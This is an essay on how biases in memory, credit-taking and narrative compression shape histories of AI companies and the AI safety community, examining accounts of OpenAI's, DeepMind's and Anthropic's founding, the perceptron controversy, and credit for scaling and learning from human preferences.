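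If only the first founder writes a memoir, readers have the claim of 40 per cent but no other founder's claim to add to it. They can't take *k* from the experiments either, because the totals there range from 103 per cent to more than 200 per cent. The calculation also applies only to shares of work, because claims of counterfactual influence can correctly total more than 100 per cent.

People in these studies overclaimed less when they were asked to think about their colleagues before judging themselves. A biographer who spends thirty hours on one person's life does nearly the opposite. An interviewer could instead ask a founder what each of the others did before asking about the founder's own part.

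### Remembered forecasts

Much of the credit in the history of AI safety goes to people who were early to take the risks seriously or to realise that larger models would keep improving. Hindsight bias affects memories of this foresight by leading people to remember an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, or their own forecast as more accurate. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before an event.

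*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), the classic test, also involved Nixon. Before his visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of one of the trips, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to give the same probabilities again, or what they would have said at the time if they couldn't remember. Finally, the students marked which events they believed had happened.

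About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The figure was 67 per cent when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84 per cent when they were three to six months apart, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events the students thought had not happened.

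Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the students' typical answers. Students who had originally given an event a probability of *x* per cent remembered giving it about 54 + 0.37*x* if they believed it had happened, and 7 + 0.63*x* if they believed it had not. An original forecast of 20 per cent would therefore be remembered as about 61 per cent in the first case and just under 20 per cent in the second. Students who had thought an event unlikely would typically remember having thought it more likely than not if they believed it had happened.

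The evidence for hindsight bias in general is broad (Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers), but some replications have failed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a related study that Fischhoff published in 1975. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. In that study, people judged how likely the outcomes of unfamiliar historical episodes had been, and some of them tried to answer as if they did not know the ending. Remembering one's own forecast is a different task, so the failures are only indirect evidence against the Nixon result.

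People's memories of their forecasts can shift even if they never learn the outcome. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* discusses an experiment by Groß and colleagues (2023), in which participants showed hindsight bias after learning facts about other objects of the same kind. Anyone who has worked in AI since 2015 has learned a lot about neural networks, so a researcher who thought in 2017 that scale would probably help a little may now sincerely remember having been sure of it. The early OpenAI employees who told Roose how Amodei's memo persuaded them could be making this error, as could people who now remember having always been worried about AI. Readers can check such memories against any forecasts the person posted at the time.

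Outside writers can also pick up hindsight bias from reference works. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have documented it in Wikipedia articles, so a biographer who consults one may read an account already slanted towards the known outcome.

### Honest error and deliberate self-presentation

Schroeder distinguishes two causes of overclaiming: egotism, where people exaggerate on purpose for a promotion or status, and egocentrism, where they attend more to their own work than to anyone else's. The experiments show that egocentrism is enough on its own, since people have little to gain from exaggerating their part in a handgrip contest. Participants also seem unaware that they are overclaiming. "They think their reporting is accurate," Schroeder told Medical Xpress (2016).

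Knowing about biases may not help people much in correcting their own. In three experiments with 969 participants, reported in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), people rated themselves as about one standard deviation less susceptible to bias than others. A founder who read the research on overclaiming might well think it described his co-founders more than himself.

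Experimenters can separate the two causes because they can change what people are thinking about and see whether the claims shrink. A reader has only the finished book, which may be the same whether a founder forgot a colleague's work or left it out on purpose. Even Neisser, who had the transcripts, could show only that Dean's line about the cancer was wrong, not whether Dean had altered it deliberately or had come to remember it that way.

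Testimony raises the same difficulty. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the non-profit he had helped to fund, and the case went to trial in 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, reported that Musk described three phases in his view of his co-founders. He was enthusiastic at first, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 thought "these guys are betraying their promise". Someone who lost trust slowly might sincerely remember it in such clear phases. But the late date also helps a claimant, because the time limit for a lawsuit can depend on when he discovered the wrong, so Musk's testimony fits either explanation.

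Pressing a witness for details doesn't reliably separate accurate memories from inaccurate ones. When Senator Howard Baker kept asking Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean admitted that he couldn't recall them, then supplied some when pressed further. The words were wrong, but Neisser thought the questioning may have made Dean more credible overall. Contradictory accounts don't prove that somebody is lying, either. Sutskever and Helen Toner, who both voted to remove Altman from OpenAI, have given conflicting accounts of what followed, and both could be sincere.

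Deliberate misstatement is easier to show when a private message from the time the author was writing the memoir gives a different account. Few readers see such messages, but for most purposes they don't need to decide whether the author was honest, because an exaggerated account of the author's role misleads them just as much whether or not the author believes it.

### The quarrel between Musk and Page

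Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was once a close friend of Musk. Many histories of OpenAI describe a night when the two argued about whether machines might replace people, and Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. In the usual telling, the argument convinced Musk that Google could not be trusted with AI, so he helped to start OpenAI.

The earliest well-known account of the argument is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was a guest. Isaacson also described it in his biography of Musk, and Cade Metz and three colleagues opened a long New York Times article with it in December 2023.

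| Account | Date | Place | Witnesses | Page's side of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | A party in Napa Valley given by Musk and his wife | Tegmark, in a growing circle of guests | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Napa Valley | Luke Nosek and Reid Hoffman, both investors | Machines that surpass people would be the next stage of evolution |
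| New York Times, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in July 2015 | A resort in Napa Valley | Some of more than 30 guests | People will merge with machines, and the best of many competing intelligences will win |

All three accounts include the accusation, with small differences in spelling. Only Isaacson gives Musk a memorable reply, in which he swears and says he likes humanity. Tegmark remembers Musk mostly asking questions, such as why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.

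The two-year difference in dates changes what the quarrel could have caused. In Isaacson's account, Musk quarrels with Page, then hears that Page wants DeepMind, tries to stop the purchase, and later helps to found OpenAI. But Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so if the quarrel happened in July 2015, Musk had opposed the purchase well before Page insulted him.

Tegmark is the better witness for the date. He was there, he gives the exact day, and he published two years later, when OpenAI was still a small laboratory. He was not neutral, since Musk had given his institute ten million dollars earlier in 2015, but he writes warmly about Page and had no obvious reason to change the date of the party. The New York Times supports his year, but its reporters may have relied partly on him. They describe Page's vision as a "digital utopia", and Tegmark calls it "digital utopianism".

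Isaacson didn't necessarily invent anything. There may have been arguments at two different birthday parties. Musk also told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night, so the scene in Isaacson's book could be a "repisode" in Neisser's sense, a memory of one event that represents years of similar conversations.

Musk's testimony does little to settle the matter. Ortutay's report of Musk's second day on the stand covers the money he gave, the control he wanted and his loss of trust in Altman, but does not mention Page. Musk is also a source for much of what others have written about the quarrel, so repeating the story under oath would expose him to a penalty for lying but would not add an independent account. Page does not seem to have told his side in public.

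The evidence supports the story that Musk and Page had a long argument about AI in front of guests in Napa Valley, almost certainly in July 2015, and that Page called Musk something like a speciesist. The evidence that this argument led to OpenAI is much weaker, because the project was already under discussion. On 25 May 2015, nearly eight weeks before the date Tegmark gives for the argument, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", so that someone other than Google would build it first. The argument may still have made Musk more determined, and his earlier talks with Page may have mattered more than the party.

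### Suleyman and Altman on their own past

Founders' writing varies in how easily others can check it. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman recalls that a few years after starting DeepMind he showed a dozen leading figures of the technology industry slides about the dangers of AI, and that they shrugged off the warning. The story makes him look far-sighted. It could well be accurate, but he names nobody in the room and gives no exact date, so a reader can't ask anyone else what they remember. The original slides would show which dangers he raised at the time.

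In his essay *Reflections*, posted in January 2025, Altman writes that when OpenAI began, its founders had no idea that they would have to build a product company or that they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015 supports the claim about capital. It said that funders had committed a billion dollars and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In 2019 the company took a billion dollars from Microsoft alone.

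The founders disagreed more than the "we" in Altman's essay suggests. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, Musk argued that they should announce a billion dollars, because the hundred million they had in mind would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He at least had some idea of the scale of the competition, though he too was discussing how much to announce and may not have expected to spend that much.

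Altman remembers being surprised by the costs, whereas hindsight bias would have led him to remember foreseeing them. That makes his memory more credible, but his surprise was also useful to him. When he posted the essay, OpenAI had just set out a plan to give its for-profit side more freedom to raise money, and was defending itself against Musk's accusation that its leaders had betrayed the original non-profit. Altman would have had more to explain if he had always known that the non-profit would run short of money.

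## How shared work becomes a founder's story

An author has to leave out most witnesses, even if they all remember perfectly. DeepMind alone had employed many hundreds of people by the time ChatGPT appeared, and a readable book has room for a few dozen. Authors therefore rely on narrative compression, in which they drop, merge or reorder events and people so that a history reads as one story. Readers want this, and much of it does no harm, but the choices tend to favour the founder.

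An author usually starts by choosing a protagonist and tells the story from that person's position. Scenes the protagonist attended stay in because somebody can describe them, while work done elsewhere gets a sentence of summary or disappears. Several researchers with similar jobs become "the team", and several meetings become one. The author also dates a change that took years by attaching it to an event readers can picture.

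Suppose a decision came out of forty meetings, and the protagonist attended ten. If the author describes eight of those ten and only two of the other thirty, the protagonist appears in 80 per cent of the scenes but attended 25 per cent of the meetings. Even if every scene is accurate, a reader who judges people's importance by how often they appear will greatly overestimate the protagonist's.

The person a book is about can also help choose its plot. UnHerd's reviewer of *The Infinity Machine* thought that Hassabis was "fashioning a persona" and seemed aware of his place in history. The reviewer also found many references in the book to the Manhattan Project and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. ChinaTalk's interview about Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, *Kevin Roose on the AGI Believers*, makes the same comparison in its subtitle, "Oppenheimer with Equity". The analogy suits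 people who fear what they are building, but it also suggests from the start that each laboratory has one director whose conscience matters most.

### The official history of the perceptron

The best-studied example of compression in the history of AI predates all of these companies. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that a version with one layer of adjustable connections had severe limits. In the usual story, their book stopped research on neural networks until the 1980s.

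Triple Ampersand (2020) compresses the history even further by repeating a common belief that the book led to an "AI winter", some fifteen years without AI research. But symbolic AI, the approach Minsky and Papert favoured, dominated the field throughout the 1970s. Its programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

The sociologist Olazaran interviewed 42 people, including Minsky and Papert, for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), and found that events unfolded more slowly. Neural networks were in trouble several years before Minsky and Papert's book came out. Rosenblatt and his competitors knew that networks with more layers could overcome some of the perceptron's limits, but nobody had found a good way to train them. By 1969 two of the three main groups, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, had moved to other work.

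Money was short as well. Marvin Denicoff, who had funded AI research at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book appeared. The Pentagon's research agency, which had far more to spend, had chosen symbolic AI. Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and a few years later Congress required military research to have a clear military use. Rosenblatt still kept working on a machine called Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak, until shortly before he died in a boating accident in 1971.

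Minsky and Papert still contributed to the crisis, even before they published their arguments, which were circulating by the mid-1960s. But their proofs covered single-layer networks, and for more complex networks they offered only what they called an intuitive judgement. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed this out in a 1970 review, to little effect.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) uses the term "official" interpretation for the belief that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be hopeless. He argues that this interpretation succeeded because symbolic AI grew into an institution with its own money and authority. Its researchers treated the matter as closed when they trained students and wrote histories. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the official history changed again.

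The participants' own accounts also changed. In 1981 Minsky told the New Yorker that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, Papert said that more than half the book reported favourable findings and that the AI field had appropriated it as proof against neural networks. Olazaran noted that both men now had an interest in playing down their part. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history gave him "a role in a romantic story", which he parodied as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. He objected to being cast as the villain, though that role credits him with as much influence over events as a hero's would.

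Histories are hard to write without turning points. The AI pioneer Allen Newell thought the emergence of symbolic AI was essentially complete by 1965, but he could find no event to mark it. Olazaran had spent much of his thesis arguing against one turning point, yet he suggested the crisis of early neural networks to Newell as another.

Olazaran's evidence has weaknesses. Most of his interviews date from 1989, twenty years after the book, so his witnesses had ordinary memory problems, and Rosenblatt could not give his side. Olazaran also holds that one side's technical superiority results from the settlement of the controversy and so can't explain it. Readers needn't accept this, since nobody's ability to train deeper networks depended on who was winning the argument. But his chronology is persuasive without the theory. If two of the three groups had already left and the third was short of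 money, neural networks would probably have declined in the 1970s without the book, though perhaps less completely.

### Credit for leaders and the problem of success

Readers and authors both tend to give leaders too much credit for results. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich tested this in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985). They found that journalists wrote more about the leadership of large companies when those companies were doing well. They also gave people short descriptions of companies and varied the results. People rated the leader as a more important cause when performance was very good or very bad than when it was middling.

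The study measured what people believe, so it can't show that leaders are unimportant. Leaders might be more responsible for extreme results. But the participants had little evidence of this beyond the results, and AI companies have extreme results, both good and bad. When a company is worth more than a trillion dollars and its founder fears that its products could end civilisation, both the success and the danger give people a reason to attribute it to one person.

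Publishers add a second bias by choosing successful subjects. In an imaginary set of a hundred AI start-ups, sixty are run by founders obsessed with winning. Obsession makes no difference in this example, so five per cent of the sixty succeed, as do five per cent of the other forty.

| Founder | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessed with winning | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Not obsessed | 2 | 38 | 40 |

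In a hypothetical group of 100 founders, five succeed, and a publisher commissions their biographies. Three of the five books describe an obsessed founder, and each has many scenes in which obsession comes just before a breakthrough. But obsession had no influence on success, because obsessed founders and the others both succeeded 5% of the time. Readers couldn't discover this from the five books, because they would also need to know about the 95 founders who have no biographer.

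According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby said the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it is messianic and distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby called this textbook for successful founders. It may be, but we would also need to know how common this trait is among founders who failed.

Hassabis's earlier games company, Elixir Studios, collapsed because its ambitions went beyond what computers could do at the time, according to Digitopoly's reviewer. He had much the same drive at DeepMind, which succeeded. A biography treats the first failure as a lesson for the later success, but if DeepMind had also failed, a historian might have treated both companies as evidence that he overreached. The reviewer makes a similar comparison with IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*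 in 2011, five years before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. But IBM lost billions of dollars trying to sell Watson's technology, and few people could name the person who led the project.

Whether someone counts as a success also depends on when the author stops writing. Mallaby's book appeared in March 2026, the same month Axios described Google DeepMind as winning the financing race. In August, Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Hassabis was losing the title of DeepMind's chief executive. Google said he was moving to an expanded role, with more time for science and long-term strategy. Three anonymous engineers described the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California and a further loss of the laboratory's independence. What Hassabis did in 2014 remains the same, but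 an author starting work that August would probably have examined his concessions to Google more closely, and might not have called the epilogue "Turing's champion".

### DeepMind's attempts at independent oversight

DeepMind's independence had been in dispute for years, and its founders' attempts to protect it matter more for AI safety than anything else in the company's history. They wanted someone other than Google's management to have a say over any AGI they built. In his book, Mallaby uses one name, "Project Mario", for all these efforts. This makes a complicated history easier to follow, but the founders tried several different arrangements over about seven years.

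When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), in The Economist's sister magazine 1843, reported that the two sides had signed an agreement giving such a board control of any AGI. A board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk, one of the outsiders invited, helped found a competitor within months. The founders then looked for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. Parmy Olson's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, reported that they had considered one used by non-profit groups and that Google had just ended the talks.

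These reports support the main outline, which is that DeepMind's leaders repeatedly asked for outside control and Google kept control. But all three authors relied on people close to a secret negotiation, so they may share informants.

Credit within DeepMind is harder to assign. Mallaby made Hassabis his protagonist but doesn't seem to have given him all the credit. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong concluded from the book that Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, and came to think considerably better of Suleyman. This is good evidence that a skilled biographer can avoid giving his protagonist too much credit, though it depends on Suleyman having agreed to talk.

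Legg is easier to overlook. He worried about the dangers of advanced AI before he helped start DeepMind, and he later supported its technical safety research. A negotiation with Google makes better scenes than a researcher choosing experiments, so any account that follows the negotiation is likely to give less space to Legg and the safety staff. Yet their research continued after the talks failed. A published method that other laboratories adopted may be a more important part of DeepMind's contribution to AI safety than a board that barely met.

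DeepMind did have one form of outside oversight. In 2016 it appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its work with the British health service, which was part of Suleyman's side of the company. The panel published two annual reports and ended after Google took over the health team in late 2018. It had nothing to do with AGI, so a story about controlling AGI can reasonably leave it out. But such a story raises the question of whether Google would tolerate outside reviewers once they were inconvenient, and the panel is useful evidence on that. A historian would want to know why it ended and whether anyone inside Google had argued for keeping it.

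Accounts that follow DeepMind's founders also tend to understate Google's reasons. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses, and the founders wanted it to keep paying while giving up control. An executive could refuse that without being indifferent to safety. A history of the same talks centered on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, might describe a subsidiary that wanted its parent company's money but not its control.

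None of these accounts can establish how much the failure mattered, because that depends on what an independent board would have done. It might have slowed DeepMind down after ChatGPT appeared, approved everything Hassabis asked for, or driven Google to put its money into its other AI laboratory, Google Brain.

### Who gets the credit for scaling

When a technical idea is credited to one founder, readers can check published papers to see who was involved. Private memos leave fewer traces. Roose gives Amodei's 2017 memo on the "big blob of compute" a large part in starting the AI race. That December, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which provided measurements for much the same idea.

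The Baidu researchers trained neural networks on growing amounts of data in four areas: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each, the error fell along a curve of the form

$$\text{error} = \alpha m^{\beta} + \gamma$$

where *m* is the number of training examples, α sets the starting level, and γ is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent β was between −0.07 and −0.35. Ten times as much data therefore removed between about 15 and 55 per cent of the avoidable error, depending on the task. Better designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper. That is close to Amodei's claim that size would achieve more than cleverness.

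The memo and the 2017 paper both had roots in Baidu's work on speech recognition, so they don't show that the idea was in the air, or that Amodei deserves little credit for it, as two independent discoveries would. Two of his co-authors on *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang, also worked on the 2017 paper. *Deep Speech 2* had already reported that errors fell by about 40 per cent with each tenfold increase in data. Its more than thirty authors are listed alphabetically, but researchers cite *Deep Speech 2* as "Amodei et al.", so a reader who knows only the citation could easily conclude that he led the work.

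The Baidu paper makes it more likely that somebody would have discovered the value of scale without Amodei's memo, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would have acted on the discovery. Baidu had the measurements but did not build GPT-3. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide that a pattern in a few experiments justified spending most of the company's computing budget on it, and the memo may have strongly influenced that decision.

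If so, Amodei still has to share the credit. Sutskever had long believed in larger networks. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, using the transformer, a network design that eight authors at Google had published the year before. Altman and Brockman raised the money. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which reported OpenAI's own measurements in 2020, had ten authors, with Jared Kaplan listed first and Amodei last. A story that runs from one memo to GPT-3 gives the memo's author credit for all of these people's work. Most of them had little reason to correct that story while the memo remained private.

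### Six authors and two laboratories

The human-preference paper is a cleaner case, because few people dispute its importance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and five colleagues dealt with goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. Their system showed a person two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. It then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

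$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The agent then practised whatever the reward model scored highly, while the person kept comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI went on to train ChatGPT with a later version of this method.

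Christiano, Tom Brown and Amodei worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked on it at DeepMind, so each company can present the method as its own contribution to safety. Anthropic also has a claim, since Amodei and Brown were among its founders and Leike joined in 2024. A biographer of Amodei would naturally present the paper as a step toward Anthropic. A historian of DeepMind would use it to show what Legg's safety researchers were doing while the founders argued with Google. Both could describe the experiment correctly and still leave readers with different ideas of who invented the method.

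Neither would have much reason to go further back. Christiano and his colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, who had trained agents from people's preferences several years earlier on simpler problems. The 2017 paper's main advance was to make the approach work with deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Akrour is little known outside the field, and a popular history of AI is unlikely to make him its protagonist. Yet this earlier work is a reason to think that somebody else would have made the same advance if Christiano's team had not, though nobody knows how soon.

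The author list doesn't show who did what, either. Christiano is listed first, which usually indicates the largest contribution, and Amodei last, where senior researchers often appear. But a reader can't tell from the order whether Amodei supplied an idea, a budget or detailed advice. Early drafts and the messages between the two laboratories could show what he contributed.

### Why the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI

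Amodei's departure from OpenAI is the event that most needs explaining, and people who tell the story give different motives for it. OpenAI announced it on 29 December 2020, which settles the small disagreement about the year. The company wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

Roose gave a related reason in a 2023 New York Times article, written after he had spent time inside Anthropic. He wrote that its founders had become concerned that OpenAI was too commercial. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said that what mattered was how a company went about it, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody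 else's vision when he could leave with people he trusted. A year earlier he had described a group within OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they needed work on safety as well as scale.

Hao puts more weight on distrust of Altman and on a struggle over who would control the technology. She reports that OpenAI staff came to call the departures "The Divorce". In her view, powerful people who fell out with Altman tended to start their own companies so that they could build AI their way.

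In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described a struggle over control at OpenAI, where he was chief scientist at the time of the dispute. A lawyer asked him about a memo he had written for the board two years earlier. In it, he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, but he also said he did not know them precisely. Amodei's plan would have reduced Sutskever's own authority, and when he testified he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which now competes with Anthropic.

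| Source | Date | Reason stressed | Position of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | 2020 | More research, less product work | The company losing the staff |
| Roose | 2023 | OpenAI had become too commercial | Reporter with access to Anthropic |
| Amodei | 2023–2024 | Safety alongside scale, and trust in the people running the company | Founder and chief executive |
| Hao | 2025 | Distrust of Altman and a struggle for control | Reporter without OpenAI's cooperation |
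| Sutskever | 2025 | Amodei wanted control of research and Brockman's removal | Former colleague with an interest in OpenAI |

The evidence doesn't favour one of these accounts over the rest. OpenAI's announcement is useful because it dates from the time, and it fits Roose's version best. But a company losing some of its leading researchers would rather describe a difference of focus than a quarrel. Amodei's work on GPT-3 is a fair reason to doubt that he objected to commerce as such, and it fits his claim that he objected to how OpenAI pursued it. Anthropic's later growth into a large commercial company proves little about what he wanted in 2020, because founders change their minds and models cost more than planned.

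Wanting power and worrying about safety are compatible motives, although Sutskever's testimony is often read as the unflattering alternative to Amodei's account. Someone who thought OpenAI's leaders could not be trusted with dangerous technology would have had a good reason to ask for control of its research, and someone who simply wanted to be in charge would have asked for it too. Amodei's demand therefore doesn't show which motive he had, and he may have had both.

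Most of these accounts are also about Amodei, although Anthropic had seven founders, including Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, and Jack Clark, who worked on policy. The seven may have left for different reasons, and they may not all have had conditions about Brockman. Some may have left mainly because the colleagues they most wanted to work with were leaving. A writer who makes Amodei the protagonist turns several decisions into one and then looks for his motive. The emails in which each founder agreed to join would be much better evidence than another interview with Amodei.

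### What a biography can do

A few people do make some decisions on their own. Digitopoly's reviewer was alarmed to learn from Mallaby's book how few people shape choices about safety. Three founders agreed to sell DeepMind to Google, and four directors voted to fire Altman. Explaining events like these depends largely on knowing what each person believed, and a biographer is better placed to find that out than someone who counts papers or grants.

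There is also firmer evidence that individual leaders can matter. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in economic growth is unlikely to have caused the change of leader. Growth did change after the deaths, most strongly under autocrats, who faced few constraints. AI companies are not countries, but the result suggests asking who could have stopped a founder. By that test, Hassabis had a good deal of influence over DeepMind's research but much less over whether Google would let it become independent.

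Long interviews can also capture a reason that no company would write down. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby concluded that the incentives for releasing AI gradually had crumbled after consumers took to ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and announced the change in far milder language. Hassabis spoke before anyone knew whether Google would catch up, so he had little chance to improve his account with hindsight. He had also argued for caution, so the remark is awkward for him and hard to dismiss as part of his persona.

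## How the AI safety community tells its own history

Mallaby came to AI safety from outside, long after much of its early history had taken place on mailing lists, at small conferences and in shared houses. Many of the people who were there have since told that history themselves, including safety researchers, their funders, and AI company staff who say they joined for the sake of safety. They have published timelines and annual reviews, as well as interviews and retrospectives in which they explain what they think happened and who was to blame.

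### Who gets asked

For *The Scaling Era*, Patel and Leech drew on about eighteen people and more than a hundred hours of podcast interviews, according to Arena's review, *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*. The guests include Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and much less famous people such as Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

The subtitle describes the book as a history of AI from 2019 to 2025, but Patel started his podcast in 2020, turned mainly to AI after the release of ChatGPT, and collected nothing for the book after November 2024. For the years when OpenAI built GPT-3 and the Amodeis left, readers must rely mostly on what guests remembered later.

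Another review, American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, points out that the book includes neither Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, nor the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Both have long argued that larger language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The book's main dissenter is François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning. The reviewer admires Patel but calls the book "a community talking to itself".

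Leech has described the words "oral history" in the title as a "protective amulet", an admission of modesty. He and the publisher disagree about which two interviews were new to the book. The publisher lists Cotra and Kaplan, but Leech, on the book's Goodreads page, named Cotra and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The publisher is probably right, because Patel had already released a podcast with Schulman in May 2024. The slip is trivial, but Leech made it within months of publication, about a book he had worked on himself.

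McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is more open about how he chose his interviewees. Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that he worked from a standard list of questions but let the conversation move beyond it. He looked for people with a range of opinions, backgrounds and seniority whom he could easily reach. One interviewee was Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and also commented on drafts.

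Nobody then at MIRI took part. McLean approached several people there, but none was available. He considered this a serious problem because many of the participants criticised MIRI. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI before moving to Anthropic, defended its research, arguing that MIRI had concentrated on theory because no AI system at the time was capable enough to be worth experimenting on.

People who have left a field are even harder to include, because they stop attending its conferences and posting on its forums. Others stay but can't speak freely. McLean finished interviewing three months before OpenAI released its former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, and some of his respondents complained that contracts limited what company researchers could say.

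Everyone McLean approached also accepted, at least to some extent, that AI might threaten human existence. In one question, he asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. This is a reasonable way to learn what people think would help, but anyone who doubted that the community could affect the outcome would have had to reject the question's premise.

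### Why a wrong date can be useful

Oral historians record people's memories and keep the recordings as sources. They have traditionally sought out people whom official archives ignore, such as miners and the formerly enslaved, and American Affairs noted that the chief executives Patel interviews are far from that tradition. The method is still relevant to AI companies because oral historians have thought harder than most journalists about what to do with a false memory.

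The Italian historian Alessandro Portelli gave the best-known answer in *The Death of Luigi Trastulli*. Police killed Trastulli, a young steelworker in Terni, in March 1949 during a protest against Italy's decision to join NATO. Many of the workers Portelli interviewed placed his death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks. Portelli confirmed the real date from written records, then asked why so many people had made the same mistake. He concluded that a brief protest against a treaty had come to seem too small an occasion for a comrade's death, and that the workers were ashamed of having done so little in response to his death. Moving it to 1953 made it part of the fight that mattered most to them.

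Portelli argued that oral sources are evidence of what people believed they were doing and what they now think they did, as well as of what happened. Accuracy still mattered, because he could learn something about the workers from their mistake only if he knew it was a mistake.

The same approach works on *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's co-founders that Anthropic published in late 2024. It contains some statements that outsiders can check, though it is easy to dismiss as advertising because the company published it about itself. One concerns Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a public commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities at set thresholds and to strengthen its safeguards as those abilities grow. One of the founders, probably Dario Amodei, recalled developing the idea with Paul Christiano in late 2022. They thought it should come from a third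 party, because rival companies would be less likely to adopt a policy that one company had invented. So Christiano designed it, and Anthropic announced its own version "within a month or two" after he announced the concept.

The public dates don't fit this. Anthropic announced its policy first, on 19 September 2023. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Christiano had founded, published its explanation of the concept on 26 September, and Christiano's own essay about such policies followed in late October. He may have presented the idea privately before Anthropic's announcement, and the founder may have been thinking of that.

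The mistake gives Christiano priority, so it doesn't obviously flatter Anthropic, but it does make the policy look more like a standard the company adopted from outside, which is what the founders had wanted it to be. Neisser thought John Dean had remembered one of his meetings with Nixon as it should have gone, and something similar may have happened here. The statement is poor evidence of the order of events but fairly good evidence of what Anthropic hoped the policy would become. Another founder called the policy the company's "holy document" and compared it to the US Constitution.

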